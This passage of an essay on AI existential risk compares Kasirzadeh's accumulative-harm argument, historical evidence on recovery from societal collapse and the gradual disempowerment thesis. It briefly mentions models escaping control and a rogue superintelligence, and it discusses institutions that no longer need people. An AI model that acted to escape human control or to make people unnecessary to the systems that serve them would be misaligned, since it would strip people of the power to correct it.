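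The year tested only part of Kasirzadeh's argument. Almost every response concerned dramatic dangers that produce visible incidents, such as hacking, biological weapons and models that escape control. The accord's four layers of control do not cover disinformation, lost jobs or unjust decisions. A slowdown in training would barely affect those harms for years, because firms and agencies are still adopting models that already exist. By December 2026 Americans had shown that they could respond to a frightening incident within weeks, at least through voluntary measures. They had done much less about the slow harms that she thinks would weaken them, and nobody was measuring whether repairs were keeping pace with the damage.

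## Whether a collapse would be permanent

Even if AI wore societies down until they collapsed worldwide, the catastrophe would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding. The damage could be permanent in three ways: everyone could die, some people could survive but never rebuild, or institutions could keep running, perhaps very efficiently, after people had lost control of them for good.

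### Why social breakdown is unlikely to kill everyone

One species usually drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, or changing the climate or habitat it needs. In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use this list to argue that a rogue superintelligence is unlikely to wipe people out. AI does none of these things at present, and it depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials.

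The list is an even better argument against extinction through social breakdown. When distrust and unemployment cause a collapse, nothing hunts people down, and a society that falls apart burns less fuel and catches fewer fish. Richards and his co-authors mention breakdowns of the social fabric and of democracy only in passing, saying that these risks "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough".

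Luisa Rodriguez argues for the same conclusion in more detail in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020). She imagines three disasters and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
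| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are personal judgements, based partly on popular books and interviews, and she calls them a first step.

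Rodriguez starts with what she calls a grace period of between a year and a decade, when survivors could live on stored food and other leftover goods while they learned to farm and fish. Learning might be hard. In the 1840s more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although the local Inuit lived well. But between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and skills they need.

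The human species could survive almost unimaginable losses. Her mildest case leaves four billion survivors, but she expects that only several tens of millions of them would live on in the long run if industrial food, water and power systems failed everywhere. She doubts the failure would be that complete, because four billion people could probably keep those systems running in some regions.

She also calculates what it would take for every group of survivors to die out. Suppose eight million people are left and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, an extremely pessimistic figure.

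| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The calculation treats each group's fate as independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make extinction more likely than it estimates. The risk depends mostly on whether a hazard can reach everyone. If there were also a 1 in 20 chance of something that killed every group, the chance of extinction in the top row would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20.

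Nuclear war probably could not kill everyone. Some climate models imply that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine, while others predict less soot in the upper atmosphere and much milder cooling. Even under the worse estimate, about three billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1960.

An engineered disease is a more plausible candidate, because it could spread for months before anyone fell ill. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. These might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and so could attack the survivors and their food at the same time.

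AI could make these hazards more likely by weakening societies, for instance if rival governments stopped talking or a failing state lost control of its laboratories. The war or the disease would be the direct cause of the deaths, so this is a version of the weaker claim that AI is a risk factor.

### What past collapses show

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity, as Roman reports in *Theories and Models*. By this definition, a society can collapse while most of its people survive, because it loses its officials, long-distance trade and specialised work but keeps its villages. Tainter explains collapse by arguing that societies solve problems by adding complexity, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the one before.

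In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, puts more weight on inequality and on elites who live by extracting wealth from everyone else. In his later book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse than before it. Kemp's view supports Kasirzadeh's claim that rising inequality weakens a society, but it also suggests that the aftermath of a collapse is not always a disaster for the majority.

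Populations have usually recovered from past declines. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, reviews archaeological research that used radiocarbon dates from the last 30,000 years to estimate how populations rose and fell. Every region in the study had repeated declines. Most recoveries took between 100 and 500 years, and the longest took about 2,000. Populations that had declined more often recovered faster. Jehn worries that modern civilisation would recover more slowly because it has been through few such declines.

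The Black Death is the best-known example of recovery. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. Europe's population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level, but the plague did little to hold back technology or the economy, according to a video script by A Happier World that summarises a chapter of the philosopher Will MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

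However, the plague killed people and left their fields, tools, courts and knowledge to the survivors. Kasirzadeh describes nearly the opposite, a collapse in which most people are alive at the start but their institutions have stopped working. Hiroshima's recovery from the atomic bomb of 1945 is also a poor comparison, because the rest of Japan could help rebuild the city.

Greece after about 1200 BC is a closer match. Its palace kingdoms fell, and writing, which only palace scribes seem to have used, disappeared with them. Greeks had no writing for roughly 400 years, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean. So a society can lose a basic skill for centuries when its institutions fail, and it may relearn the skill from neighbours who never lost it.

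The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, and Rodriguez notes that many other societies collapsed permanently while humanity survived. This record is also subject to the survivorship bias that Jedlička acknowledges, since nobody would be left to study a collapse that had ended the species. History is therefore good evidence that regions recover, often with outside help, but much weaker evidence about recovery from a global collapse, when no outside help would be available.

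### Why a modern collapse might be harder to undo

Tainter argued in 1988 that a modern state can no longer collapse alone, because a rival would absorb it or an ally would prop it up. He thought any future collapse would be global. Rodriguez replies that almost no disaster would strike every region equally. New Zealand, for example, produces far more food than its people eat and generates most of its electricity from rivers, although it imports its petrol and diesel. A few such places could help the rest of the world recover, as the Phoenicians helped Greece.

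Lost skills are the obstacle to recovery that AI could worsen most directly, because the systems people had come to rely on would stop when the electricity did. Survivors would still have libraries and machines to take apart, but whether these were enough would depend on how many people with practical experience were left to teach the rest. If reliance on AI had left fewer such people by 2040, the same collapse would be harder to recover from then than today.

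Jehn's estimates suggest that even survivors who lost nearly everything would eventually recover, in about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That includes around 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industrialise. Survivors who kept farming, writing and metalwork would mainly need to industrialise again, which he puts at 500 years.

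Natural disasters would be unlikely to wipe out the survivors of a collapse before they could rebuild. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019, based on how long the human genus has survived, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 0.6% over 5,000 years.

Such a long recovery counts as an existential catastrophe under some definitions but not others. Bostrom would not count it, because five thousand years is a tiny part of the billion-year future he had in mind. It would count under Cappelen and colleagues' definition of survival if the population stayed very low throughout.

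Jehn's figures measure how long each step took where it happened, so they can't show how often a step would fail. He thinks survivors would probably get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the environment was still in reasonable shape. He is much less sure that they would industrialise again. Industrialisation has happened independently only once, in Britain. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it had industrial countries to learn from.

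Britain also had plentiful coal near the surface, much of which people have since burned. A Happier World warns that a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily mined coal. The loss of this coal is the strongest reason to think a collapse could last, because trust and good government could not restore it.

But survivors would have some advantages over eighteenth-century Britons. They could melt down and reuse the huge amounts of metal that people have already mined and refined. Some easily mined coal remains, rivers can drive generators, and Brazil still makes iron with charcoal. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Jehn points out that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows much earlier than they did, but nobody had the idea.

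Modern weapons could make a collapse worse. States hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and desperate governments might use them while they still could. Kemp considers these weapons one reason a collapse today would be far more dangerous than earlier ones. The nuclear danger would shrink with time, since most modern warheads need fresh tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years. But survivors with basic laboratory skills could still grow dangerous microbes.

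None of these obstacles looks insurmountable alone, and Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, takes a similar view of their combined effect. In a comment on the video by A Happier World, he wrote that extinction through collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely but impossible to rule out.

### Recovering into a worse world

A civilisation that recovers could collapse again. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of a series of collapses, each harder to recover from than the last. Suppose a collapsed civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering, and each recovered civilisation has an even chance of collapsing again before it becomes secure. The chance of an eventual permanent collapse is then about 18%, compared with 10% from the first collapse alone. If the chance of recovery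 also falls by ten percentage points with each collapse, as fuels run out, the chance of a permanent collapse is about 28%.

Belfield thinks a more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. The values that survive could be worse than today's. This concern fits Kasirzadeh's scenario well, because people who had lived through decades of surveillance and propaganda might rebuild with little experience of anything else. But a collapse would also shut down the cameras, feeds and chatbots, and small groups that had to farm together would have strong reasons to trust one another again. Nobody knows whether the effects of surveillance and propaganda would outlast these changes.

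### Institutions that no longer need people

Humanity could also lose its future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for around 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Cultures also depend on people, so a harmful ideology tends to disappear if it destroys those who believe it.

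AI that could do nearly all work more cheaply than people would remove these reasons. Firms that kept people in charge would lose customers to firms that did not, and states would fear falling behind their rivals. The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such states depend less on their citizens and often give them less say.

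Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 2,000, while the share that people spend falls from 70% to 5%. Their spending rises from 70 units to 100, so they are over 40% richer, but almost all of the economy now serves other purposes. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the other 95% of spending pushes up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food or heating.

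Other parts of society might not be able to correct this. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone a basic income, which governments fail to do in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, citizens could live without jobs. But they would depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. A policy that would relieve the strains in her scenario could therefore make disempowerment worse.

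Kulveit and colleagues can explain why this outcome would last, which Kasirzadeh cannot do for a collapse. People have usually restrained bad governments by withholding something, as when workers strike, taxpayers refuse to pay, or soldiers refuse to fire. Past tyrannies did terrible harm, but they needed people and eventually broke down if they failed to meet basic needs. A government funded by AI profits and protected by automated police would need nothing that its citizens could withhold.

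There are good reasons to doubt that people who lose their economic usefulness must also lose power. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, partly because it was already a stable one. Politicians court retired people because they vote, even though they do no paid work. People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. But both examples come from states that still need human workers for almost everything else. And ownership doesn't guarantee power, since English landowners were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

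The gradual disempowerment argument also assumes much more capable machines than Kasirzadeh's does. Richards and colleagues observe that a superintelligence could manage without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically. They count each major step towards this as a checkpoint. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each step will look profitable, so nobody will want to stop there. In late 2026 people still do most of this work, so the evidence for gradual disempowerment is mainly analogies, such as the comparison with oil states.

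### Whose functions a resilient system preserves

A resilient system keeps essentially the same functions through a disturbance, whoever those functions serve. If a city ran its power grid, police, tax office and food deliveries with almost no staff, had several suppliers for everything and repaired faults within minutes, it would keep going through a pandemic, a general strike or an uprising. By the tests that support the resilience reply, this city would do better than any that exists today, but its residents might have no way to change how it is run.

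Jedlička counts strikes and protests as society correcting itself, but they would be disturbances to such a city, and a resilient one would absorb them. In the ball-and-valley picture, people would push the ball uphill and it would keep rolling back. The resilience reply therefore answers fears of collapse well, but resilience would not protect against gradual disempowerment and might help make it permanent.

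Only some ways of making institutions more resilient also keep people necessary. If a hospital backs up its AI system with a second one from another company, it can survive a fault in either, but it doesn't need its staff any more than before. If it keeps nurses who can work without any AI, it survives the fault and still depends on people. Nurses cost more, so competition favours the second AI system. Kulveit and colleagues accept that rules such as compulsory human oversight would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that firms and states would try to get round the rules. They expect such rules mainly to delay gradual human disempowerment, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

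Monitoring would need to change too, because slower repairs would be a warning of collapse, but repairs could get faster as people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

### A different argument from Kasirzadeh's

Both arguments describe an existential catastrophe caused by many small changes, including job losses and surveillance. They differ on nearly everything that follows.

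| | Accumulative hypothesis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to institutions | They weaken, then collapse | They keep working, perhaps better than before |
| Trigger | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| AI required | Existing systems, in wide use | Systems that can replace people in nearly all work |
| Effect of resilience | Helps to prevent the catastrophe | May help to preserve it |
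| Why the outcome would last | Survivors could not rebuild | People would have nothing left to withhold |

The same evidence can therefore count against one argument but not the other. Strong growth, reliable services and falling crime would be evidence against the accumulative hypothesis, but Kulveit and colleagues expect all three during relative disempowerment. A halt in AI progress would remove most of the danger they describe but leave accumulative risk in place.

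Existing strains could still lead to disempowerment. A government that fears riots might automate its police, a bankrupt council might replace its staff with AI, and voters who no longer trust one another might accept more surveillance. Each decision would ease a strain and make people a little less necessary. AI would then have turned social strains into an existential catastrophe without a collapse, and that outcome is easier to imagine as permanent than a ruined world that nobody manages to rebuild. But it would no longer be the outcome that the accumulative hypothesis describes. A worldwide collapse might even reverse the process, because the data centres would lose power and people would have to run things by hand again.
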